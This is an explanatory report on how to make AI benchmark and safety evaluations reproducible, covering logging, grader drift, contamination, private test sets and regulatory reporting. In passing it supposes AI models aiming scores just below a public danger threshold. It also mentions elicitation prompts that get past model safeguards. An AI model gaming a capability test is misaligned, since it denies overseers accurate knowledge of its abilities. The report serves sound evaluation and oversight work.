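Requests time out, providers limit how many a user can send, and safety filters block some replies. A harness may then try again, drop the item or mark it wrong, and each choice can give a different score. Sarkar first reported that models from two companies were "structurally inaccessible". He later withdrew the claim because his own program's time limit was the most likely reason that one of them, a DeepSeek model, had failed on all 27 logged attempts. By then the host had retired the model, so he could no longer confirm this. A log of each failed request, with its error message and time limit, would probably have shown the cause.

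Sarkar had measured some prompts in more than one campaign. When he changed the rule for choosing between the duplicates, four of the eight rows in his results table changed and the headline figure moved by 7 percentage points. He now publishes a table showing which campaign each measurement came from. NAAIMES recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, which is simpler and would help here. Logging should start with the first request. Partway through his work, Sarkar added the option to save raw outputs, so he has them for only 20 of his 22 prompts.

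A run can also finish without errors when the model is working badly, for example because the provider may be serving a compressed version or the software may be wrapping prompts in the wrong template. NAAIMES advises evaluators to try a small set of items first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published scores. Evaluators can then record this trial so that a later team can repeat it before paying for a full run.

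### Graders that change

When the grader is a language model, it can change in all the same ways as the model under test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that mark essays. All five updates changed how severely the model marked, in no consistent direction. One update to Claude Sonnet improved a standard measure of agreement between markers, and the next update reduced it by more.

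A new version of a judge model can be more lenient or stricter than the old one or, worse, give almost every item the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new version of Gemma looked stricter on a small constructed set, but much less so on the main pool, where the difference might have been chance. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and using it to choose the top 30% would have replaced 59% of the old version's choices.

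A routine check would have missed the problem with Mistral, because the software read every score without error and the model still wrote a specific comment on each proposal. When asked only to list defects, the model could still distinguish good proposals from flawed ones. It also still distinguished between pieces of code in a separate review task. It failed only at turning its comments on proposals into scores, so authors need to test a grader on the items it will mark.

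Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new grader version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before adopting it. If the new version gives nearly every item the same score, evaluators should not use it. If its ranking of the items differs from the old version's by more than two runs of the same version differ, they should regrade everything. If the whole scale has shifted but the order is unchanged, they can adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the procedure needs more testing, although it gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

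Authors should record the grader's dated identifier, settings and complete prompt. The prompt matters even when the model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to separate changes in a grader from changes in the system it marks, simulated one kind of grader change by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided. Saving the system's answers makes the two kinds of change much easier to separate, because a later team can give the same answers to the current grader. Any change in the marks beyond the grader's usual variation must then come from the grader.

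### Websites, packages and limits for agents

Agent evaluations depend on more things that can change than question-and-answer tests do. These include websites, as OSWorld's broken website tasks show, and packages (software that a program borrows from elsewhere). Authors can record exact package versions in a lock file and identify the environment image by its digital fingerprint. They should also note whether the agent had internet access.

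Software packages can even change which questions a test includes. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a suite of benchmarks with its own harness, and compared each item with HELM's published records. In one test, models judge whether two shop listings describe the same product. The rerun of that test followed the official recipe but contained none of the original examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A saved list of item identifiers would have revealed this immediately.

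For websites, the best substitute is a timestamped copy of every page the agent received. Someone checking the original run can then see what the agent saw. These copies are less useful for testing a new agent, which may follow links that the first one ignored. A benchmark that other people will use therefore needs a self-contained copy of the site.

Researchers should also record the maximum number of steps and tokens an agent could use, the time allowed, and how many attempts ended because they reached a limit. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents.

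An entry for a simple test can be short. This one is for an invented test of 400 questions.

| Condition | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | model-a-2026-03-14, through the developer's own API |
| Sampling | temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, no more than 4,000 tokens per reply, no seed |
| Reasoning budget | effort "high", no more than 16,000 tokens |
| System prompt | full text in system.txt |
| Harness | commit 4f1c9e2 (the code for one exact version), package versions in a lock file |
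| Grader | judge-b-2026-01-20, prompt version 3, temperature 0 |
| Run dates | 2 to 4 June 2026, with a time on every request |
| Number of runs | 5 per question, all labelled "final" |
| Failures and retries | 11 of 2,000 requests timed out after 120 seconds; 9 succeeded on a second try; 2 counted as wrong |
| Saved outputs | every raw reply, error message and grader reply |

If the provider does not disclose a setting, the authors should write that down as well, since a blank might mean that they forgot.

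### How much published results leave out

Published results rarely come with a record like this. In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues used *Evaluation Cards* to audit public results. Their abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body of the paper gives 101,955 and 12. The result counts differ by about 0.1%, too little to affect the findings.

They divided the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields they considered the minimum for a rerun. For most tests, the minimum is only the temperature, which 93.9% of combinations lacked, and the maximum reply length, which 95.6% lacked. For agents, it also includes the evaluation plan and the limits, which no result had. The minimum leaves out seeds and hardware, so even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to rerun. However, the collection draws heavily on leaderboards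 and harness logs, so some of the missing settings may be in a paper or an appendix that the software did not read.

The benchmarks themselves were also sparsely documented, with the median of 10.7% mentioned earlier. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and independent evaluators, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while independent evaluators filled in 16.6% on average. This is a problem for regulators who rely on developers' reports.

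Independent confirmation is rare too. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps probably reflect different settings or chance, since the threshold doesn't account for either. Readers cannot tell which gaps these are without the missing fields.

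### A common format for results

The run data in that audit came from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. Batzner and colleagues illustrate the need for one with two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the evaluation harness. The database can hold both scores, each with its source and settings.

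Each record is a structured text file about one run. It contains

- the source of the result, including whether the developer or an independent party ran the test
- the model, and the company or software that served it
- the settings, such as temperature, with unknown ones explicitly marked as missing
- the scores, and what each metric means.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 or 8.79 on the same text, depending on whether the calculation divides by tokens or by words.

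An optional second file holds the prompt, reply and score for each item, and for agents it can include every tool call. Software converts logs from three popular harnesses and checks that each submission fits the format. Accepted records never change, so contributors have to publish corrections separately. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

The HELM comparison shows how item-level files are useful. On one reasoning test, the official record for Pythia, an open model, consisted of empty replies with a score of zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers and low scores. On another test, about 92% of the item scores matched, which fits ordinary random variation. But the files did not always show the cause of a mismatch, because the original records lacked details of how the model was served. Across the 31 sources in the database, weighted equally, records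 always named the model but gave the temperature in only 23% of cases and the serving platform in 27%.

Automatic logging seems the most promising remedy, since few people like filling in forms. AISI is working on the problem with the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever and *Evaluation Cards*. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented their project on 22 September. AISI develops Inspect, a harness that logs each run, and Every Eval Ever can already convert logs from Inspect and two other harnesses. An evaluator who uses Inspect can produce a fairly complete record with little extra work.

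### Testing whether a rerun agrees

Suppose a model scored 75% on a 400-question test, and another team reruns the test and gets 71%. The team needs to know how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting question i right on any one run. Its mark on that question, 1 or 0, has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding these up gives the variance of the number of right answers in one run, and the difference between two independent runs has twice that variance. Dividing by the number of questions n turns the count into a score, so

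SD(difference) = √( 2 Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

Questions that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, add nothing. Say that it always gets 250 right and 50 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 100. Then

SD(difference) = √(2 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 400 ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. The 4-point drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Something has probably changed.

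A more familiar formula treats the questions in each run as a fresh sample. It gives √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 3.1 points, so the same drop is only 1.3 standard deviations and looks like chance. This formula allows for one run getting harder questions, which can't happen here because both runs used the same ones. It is right for claims about questions of this kind in general, but for a rerun it sets the threshold for significance too high, at about 6 points instead of the correct test's 3.5.

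The team must estimate the chances pᵢ from item-level marks. If the original authors ran each question k times and the model was right in a share q of them, the best simple estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is q(1 − q) × k/(k − 1). A question with three right answers out of five contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.3. With only one original run and one rerun, the team can count the questions whose mark changed. Suppose 33 went from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right. If nothing has changed, each direction is equally likely, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is √50 questions, or about 7. The observed difference of 16 is again about 2.3 standard deviations.

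Repeated runs make the test more sensitive. If both teams average five runs, the standard deviation of the difference in this example falls from 1.8 points to 0.8, so a drop of 2 points becomes notable.

The formula assumes that chance affects each question separately. A server fault or a bad configuration can affect many questions at once, making whole runs vary more than the formula predicts. The original authors can check for this by repeating the test on different days. In the example, single runs should have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, and a much larger spread would suggest a common cause.

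A significant drop in score on a rerun could have several causes. Researchers can check the grader by using the current version to regrade the saved answers, and check the harness by rerunning an open model from the original study. If both checks reproduce the old results, the most likely cause is the commercial model or its servers.

The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that two results agree, since a small or noisy test may miss a real change. To claim agreement, a team should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. If the rerun had scored 74%, the 95% interval for the change would run from a drop of 4.5 points to a rise of 2.5, so the team could report agreement. If the team had only the two totals, it would have to use the fresh-sample formula, which gives an interval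 from a drop of 7 points to a rise of 5, too wide to support that claim.

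## Handling material that cannot be made public

Privacy, copyright or the risk that developers will train on test items can prevent authors from publishing a complete record. Authors then have to decide how little they can withhold and what they can offer readers instead.

### Reasons and excuses

Authors can test a reason for secrecy by naming the harm that release would cause and the exact files that would cause it. For example, the risk of contamination, where a model is trained on test material, justifies withholding the questions and answers, but not the analysis script or the score for each item. If a restriction also covers harmless files, it is probably there for convenience.

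| Reason | Question to ask | What authors can often release anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | Are the items really secret from the companies whose models take the test? | some of the items, the grader, marks under coded identifiers |
| Hazardous content | Would the file help someone do harm beyond what a web search would? | harmless items of the same form, marks by category |
| Personal data | Could the authors remove identifying details or ask for consent? | summaries, made-up records in the same format |
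| Third-party licences | Which clause forbids copying, and did the authors ask the owner? | identifiers, and instructions for getting the originals |
| Commercial secrets | What would a competitor learn from this particular file? | the method, total scores, an outside auditor's findings |

Commercial secrecy is the easiest justification for withholding material to overuse, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a file contains a secret, and confidentiality agreements between developers and evaluators can hide even the terms. Licence restrictions are easier to check, and licences often permit more than authors assume. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test for software that detects malicious add-ons for AI agents, includes a readable text version of all 9,740 entries. For original packages that its makers are not allowed to republish, it gives the exact source version, instructions for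 obtaining it and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file), so that users can download a package themselves and confirm that it is the same one. This does not work if the original host deletes the package.

### The price of openness at SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects whose developers had already solved them. The model gets a description of the problem and the old code, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaner version of the original, public SWE-bench. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers helped check the tasks, with three reviewing each one. Epoch once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks still had errors.

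OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

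The tests could also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed. Many of these solutions were not good enough to merge. METR did not need to run any models for this because it could use Epoch's runs.

Openness also had a drawback. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's identifier. On another task, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the later software version that introduced the setting.

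Keeping the benchmark private would have prevented METR's check but left much of the contamination in place, because the solutions were already public in the projects' own code.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks judged 200 to be broken when AI agents did most of the work and 249 when engineers did it. Developers had been relying on this faulty test while the best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

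### Public splits and samples

Authors can publish part of a test and keep the rest private as a hold-out, so that nobody can train models on it. The NeurIPS 2026 Evaluations & Datasets Track allows this if the paper describes the hold-out and the public part is the main contribution. The public part may include a test set collected by the same protocol as the private one.

If the public and private parts of a benchmark are alike, readers can judge the private items by the public ones. They can also compare a model's scores on the two parts, since a model trained on the public items should do better on those. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, made this comparison for 47 model configurations. The public and private results correlated at about 0.97 and were close to equal, so no model showed an obvious advantage on the public part.

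When a model scores higher on the public items than on the private ones, the cause may be unclear. *CleanScore* (2026) uses a private set of control questions to measure how much better a model does on a benchmark's public version. In an experiment with planted contamination, the advantage was 0.187 for a model that had seen the test set and close to zero for models trained only on the legitimate training data. But the method cannot distinguish contamination from a difference in form between the two sets. Authors can reduce this problem by writing all the items first and then dividing them at random into public and private sets.

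Equal scores on the public and held-out parts of a benchmark do not rule out contamination, because it can affect both parts equally. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that a hold-out blocks only the direct leak of test items. A model may still have trained on the documents that the questions were based on, such as the public solutions behind SWE-bench. Its training data may include news that reveals the answer to a forecasting question. It may have seen so many questions of the same pattern that it can answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. An agent may also find the answers during the test, which is why Epoch blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

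*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists publishing the questions without the answers as a middle option. Readers can then check whether the questions are clear, but not whether the answer key is right. Developers can still write their own answers and train on those.

Releasing a random sample is useful when a full public split would reveal too much. If 100 randomly chosen items contain no faults, a reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all items are faulty, because at a fault rate of 3% the chance of drawing 100 sound items is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This works only if the sample is random, and readers cannot tell whether authors who drew it themselves picked their best items.

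### Fixing the private set in advance

Authors who keep a test private can publish its hash before running it. A hash is a short code computed from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. Anyone who later gets the file can therefore confirm that the authors did not swap awkward items for better ones. The hash needs a reliable date, which a deposit in an independent archive can provide.

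In cryptography, a commitment is a published code that lets readers check withheld content once it is released. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the two properties a commitment needs: the code must reveal nothing about the content (hiding), and whoever published it must be unable to match it to different content later (binding). An ordinary hash of a very short file is not hiding. If the file contains only an answer from A to D, a reader can hash all four letters and see which result matches the published code. Researchers can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it.

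*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests medical physics calculations. Its software generates 600 public items, which anyone can run, and 1,200 test items, which come from a secret key. Nusrat published one hash that fixes the numbers in the test items and others that fix their wording and the grader. The release also gives every model's result on each test item under a coded identifier. If the test items leak, a new key will produce a fresh set.

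After the runs, Nusrat found that some items about radiation shielding misstated a rule in the official report they were based on or left a point unresolved. The four best models had only nine answers marked wrong in total, and four of those agreed with the report. Nusrat kept the original marks and published the effect of the errors. The hashes guaranteed only that the items had not changed, so they could not rule out errors of this kind.

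Authors can also use hashes to prove that a sample is random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes that authors hash every item separately, with a salt, and register the list with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that neither the authors nor the auditors control produces a random number. A fixed formula uses this number to select the items that the authors must reveal. The authors cannot predict the selection before they register the list, and they cannot change the items afterwards. Any selected item they fail to reveal counts against them.

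If each item has a probability p of selection and k items are faulty, all the faulty ones escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A random 10% sample of the private items has a more than 99% chance of including at least one faulty item if 50 are faulty, 65% if ten are, and 10% if only one is. A sample will therefore usually expose widespread faults but can easily miss rare ones, and a reviewer still has to recognise the fault. The released items are also no longer secret and need to be replaced.

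Authors could cheat by registering the same data repeatedly with new salts and showing only the most favourable draw. If ten of 1,000 items are faulty, the chance that the draw misses all of them rises from 35% with one draw to 88% with the best of five. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the auditors choose a name for the audit in advance and query the servers for what the authors registered under that name.

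The guarantee applies only to items on the registered list, and the list itself may be biased. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) gives the extreme example of a test built only from questions that model A can answer and model B cannot. Each item in a random sample from that test would look fine, but A's lead would be meaningless.

### Gates, scoring servers and outside reruns

Gated access admits only people who meet stated conditions. It suits personal data well because those people can check everything. NeurIPS permits it only where it serves the public good, for instance with sensitive medical data. The procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly and be guaranteed to run for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical data archive open to anyone who learns the rules for handling data about people and agrees to them. Authors who misuse gated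 access, for example to keep data behind a transfer agreement, risk rejection without review. NeurIPS also asks authors to choose the most open data licence that the constraints allow.

Gated access can fail if whoever controls it refuses critics or stops answering requests. It also does little to prevent contamination, because a model developer's employees can register like anyone else.

A hosted scoring server keeps the items private and returns a score when users submit answers or a model. Other teams can compare new models under the same rules, but they cannot see whether a question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. They can also submit many times and report only the best result. In the earlier example of a 400-question test, chance made single runs of one model vary by about 1.25 points. Someone who submitted that model 20 times and kept the highest score would gain about 2.3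 points on average. Limiting submissions and publishing every score both help.

A trusted third party can instead rerun the evaluation with the private files. This gives readers independent evidence that the score came from the stated items and harness but, as in the chemistry example, will not expose a faulty grader. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, includes a procedure for a third party to audit its private items without seeing them. It offers protection only for entries that its maintainers can rerun.

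None of these arrangements keeps the questions from a company that runs its model on its own servers, because the company receives every prompt. Nusrat acknowledges this for MedPhysBench. Evaluators can ask for a contract that forbids the company to store the prompts, but readers have no way to check that the company complies.

Some tests need to be secret only until they are over. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam, partly because outsiders cannot audit closed benchmarks and developers can still privately test many versions on them. If organisers accept no changes to the models after the exam starts, they can publish all the questions once they have the scores, but they need new questions for every round.

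### Marker strings and planted answers

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that authors put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included text that contained it.

Canary strings rely on developers to filter out text that contains them, and some do not. Google instead filters out text that contains known benchmark questions, whether or not it has a canary. People may also copy the questions without the string, or quote the string when discussing the benchmark, so a model can be trained on one without the other. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test files as well as filtering strictly by canary. Authors with a private hold-out set should give it its own canary, so that they can distinguish a leak of its items from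 ordinary copying of the public ones.

Planted answers give stronger evidence. *DyePack* (2025) mixes a few items into the test whose patterns are linked to randomly chosen answers. A model that has never seen the test can match these answers only by luck. In a simplified version with ten planted items and four options each, the chance of matching seven or more is about 0.35%, so a model that matches that many has very probably trained on the test. Anyone with the list of planted answers can run this check on a commercial model, because the check needs only the model's replies.

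*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses a language model to rephrase all the questions so that their wording carries a secret statistical pattern. A model trained on the questions picks up traces of the pattern, and the benchmark's owner can calculate how likely those traces would be by chance. Both methods can miss training on paraphrased questions, and neither can detect that a model learned the answers from the original sources.

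### Who had access to FrontierMath

Readers can judge a private test only if they know who has seen it. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, almost all of them private. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A contractor complained that contributing mathematicians had not known this. Fortune (2025) reported in January that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologised.

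Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions except for a planned hold-out. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It also needed permission to announce OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

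Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no evidence that it trained on them. But a developer with access to a test can benefit without training on it, for example by trying many versions of a model on the test and keeping the one that scores best.

For the hold-out, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions for 50 problems but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. This seems right, since a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Epoch later withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a harder set, from OpenAI.

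The scores give no clear sign that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of the 237 main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the withheld Tier 4 problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the rest. However, the held-out sets are too small to settle whether access helped. The 10-point gap on the main set has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points.

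Outsiders also had little chance to find mistakes in the problems, since only twelve are public. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. At that error rate, twelve problems drawn at random would almost certainly have included a faulty one (1 − 0.58¹² ≈ 99.9%), but even an expert might have needed hours to notice it. Publishing every problem might not have exposed the errors much sooner, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after that benchmark's release.

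Epoch's benchmark page now states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That statement reveals none of the problems, so the risk of contamination was never a reason to withhold it.

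## Evaluations made for regulators and release decisions

A governance-oriented evaluation is meant to inform a regulator, a law, a safety policy or a decision to release a model. Faulty scores can do more damage when a company or government acts on them. A faulty score on FrontierMath, by comparison, mostly misleads people about which model is better at mathematics.

Many of these evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or test the safeguards meant to prevent this. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Other evaluations test whether a system meets a law or technical standard, for example whether a chatbot tells people that they are talking to a machine. The readers of these results may be regulators or insurers with little technical knowledge. In its *Comment on NIST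 AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons urged NIST to consider such readers, because evaluation results increasingly inform certification, legal compliance and insurance.

### Why outsiders struggle to repeat them

Developers run many dangerous-capability tests themselves (first-party evaluation), since nobody else can query an unreleased model without their permission. Independent groups also run such tests (third-party evaluation), but a company may refuse to take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. In December the British government told Parliament in a written answer (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026) that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both statements can be true, but the government's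 answer does not mention the exception.

After the release, an outsider can test only the public version. It may differ from the version tested for the developer's safety report, and its safeguards may block answers to the test questions. If the developer tested a version without safeguards, an outsider who gets a lower score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked its answers.

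The method of a dangerous-capability test can be as sensitive as its questions. In a process called elicitation, evaluators use special prompts, tools or further training to get the model's best performance. A prompt that gets past the safeguards in a test would also work for an attacker, so the evaluators may have to withhold it. But readers most need details of the elicitation when the score is low, because a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one.

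Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed the terms of a review they wrote for METR. Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto its publication. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. Disclosing the terms helps, but readers never see vetoed reviews, so the reviews published under such terms could be more favourable than those withheld.

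Even with the full record, two careful groups could reach different conclusions, because experts often combine test scores with surveys, interviews and forecasts. They also tend to do this after the release decision. METR's review of the risks from models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. If a late check finds a problem, a company can withdraw a model from its own service but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

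### The records behind a verdict

An invented developer has a policy that a model needs extra protections if it can answer 20% of the questions in a laboratory test. Its new model answers 8 of the 50 questions, or 16%. If the policy compares the score itself with the threshold, the company can release the model without the extra protections. A more cautious policy would use the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval,

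U = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.16 + 1.645 × √(0.16 × 0.84/50) ≈ 0.245

or about 25%, and the company would have to add them. The model's answers and marks are identical in both cases. Anyone checking the decision therefore needs the threshold and the rule for applying it, with evidence that the company fixed both before it saw the score. Otherwise the company could have raised the threshold from 15% to 20% afterwards.

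Tests of legal compliance also need a mapping from the legal text to the test items. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. One team might test this by having simulated users ask "Are you human?", while another might check what the chatbot tells users who never ask. A chatbot that answers honestly but never volunteers the information would pass only the first test. The mapping should list each clause, the evaluators' reading of it and the items that test it. It should also give the date of the legal text, because lawmakers amend laws and regulators issue guidance on words like "obvious".

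Whether a chatbot's notice was clear enough is a matter of judgement, so the evaluators might ask three lawyers to code each of 200 conversations. Suppose the standard requires 95% of conversations to comply. All three lawyers accept 184, two accept another 8, and at least two reject the remaining 8. The chatbot passes if a majority is enough, because 192 conversations (96%) comply, but fails if all three must agree, because only 184 (92%) do. Readers could not see that the result depends on this choice from a file with only one final label per conversation.

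| Record | What a reader can check with it |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold, with the date when someone fixed it | whether anyone moved it after seeing the score |
| Mapping from legal text to test items, with the version of the law | whether the items test the duty that applied at the time |
| Each coder's own judgements | how far the verdict depends on the way the evaluators settled disagreements |
| Rule that turns scores into a verdict | whether the verdict follows from the scores |
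| List of redactions, with who asked for each and why | which conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders cannot see |

None of these records need contain a hazardous question. Outsiders also need to know the threshold, because they cannot assess a decision without knowing what would have changed it. If the questions are fixed, a public threshold could let a company's staff or models aim just below it, which is a reason to replace the questions regularly rather than keep the threshold secret.

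### What the EU, NIST and STREAM ask for

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security matters only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to be classed as posing systemic risk under the Act. The law firm BCLP notes that these companies must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks before putting the model on the market. From 2 August 2026, under the timetable in the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could demand information, access to models or recalls.

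*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats reproducibility as one part of scientific rigour. A company can support a claim of reproducibility by having an independent team successfully rerun the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office its evaluation data, code and environment. Its report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

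Five samples give a good idea of what a test is like but would reliably reveal only widespread faults. If the grader had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of those errors. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The public sees much less, because companies need to publish only a summary and may leave out anything commercially sensitive or anything that would weaken their safeguards.

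Appendix 3.2 of the code also requires companies to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the public reports of eight companies with this requirement, looking for details such as whether a model had flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests.

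Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions described in an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company does not need them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a good deal, since few organisations have both the expertise and the security for this work.

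NIST's guidance is less demanding. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices. The draft concerns automated benchmarks for language models, so it leaves out much of what goes into a release decision, such as interviews with experts. The related guide from NAAIMES also excludes testing in which people attack a model's safeguards. It excludes the interpretation of results too, so an evaluator could follow it closely and document a run very well but have no advice on how to turn the scores into a verdict.

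STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, comes closer to meeting the needs of a release decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories: the threat a test is meant to measure, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, comparisons with people, and the interpretation of the results. For example, developers should state which version of the model they tested, how it relates to the released version, and which results would show or rule out a dangerous capability.

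McCaslin and colleagues want reports to contain enough information for outsiders to judge how rigorous an evaluation was. A developer could probably meet every criterion without enabling anyone to rerun the test. Letting outsiders judge rigour seems the right aim for hazardous material, where a full release would be irresponsible but a reader can still ask how many questions there were, who wrote the answer key and how hard the evaluators tried. McCaslin and colleagues include examples of good reporting and expect to revise the standard as the science improves.

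### Developers' reports and outside reviews

Developers often report less than independent evaluators. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and independent evaluators 16.6%. The audit covered public benchmark results in general, so it cannot show how well developers document their tests for dangerous capabilities. Independent evaluators also left most of the fields empty, so a regulator could not get a complete record just by replacing developers' reports with independent ones.

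A closer reading of a few safety reports gives a better impression of developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed at the time. Each included useful details that the others lacked, so developers could improve by copying one another. All three were weak on example test questions and exact elicitation conditions. They came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have been following it.

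Outside reviewers with access to a company's evidence can find errors that no checklist of reported fields would reveal. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. In a review released in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options.

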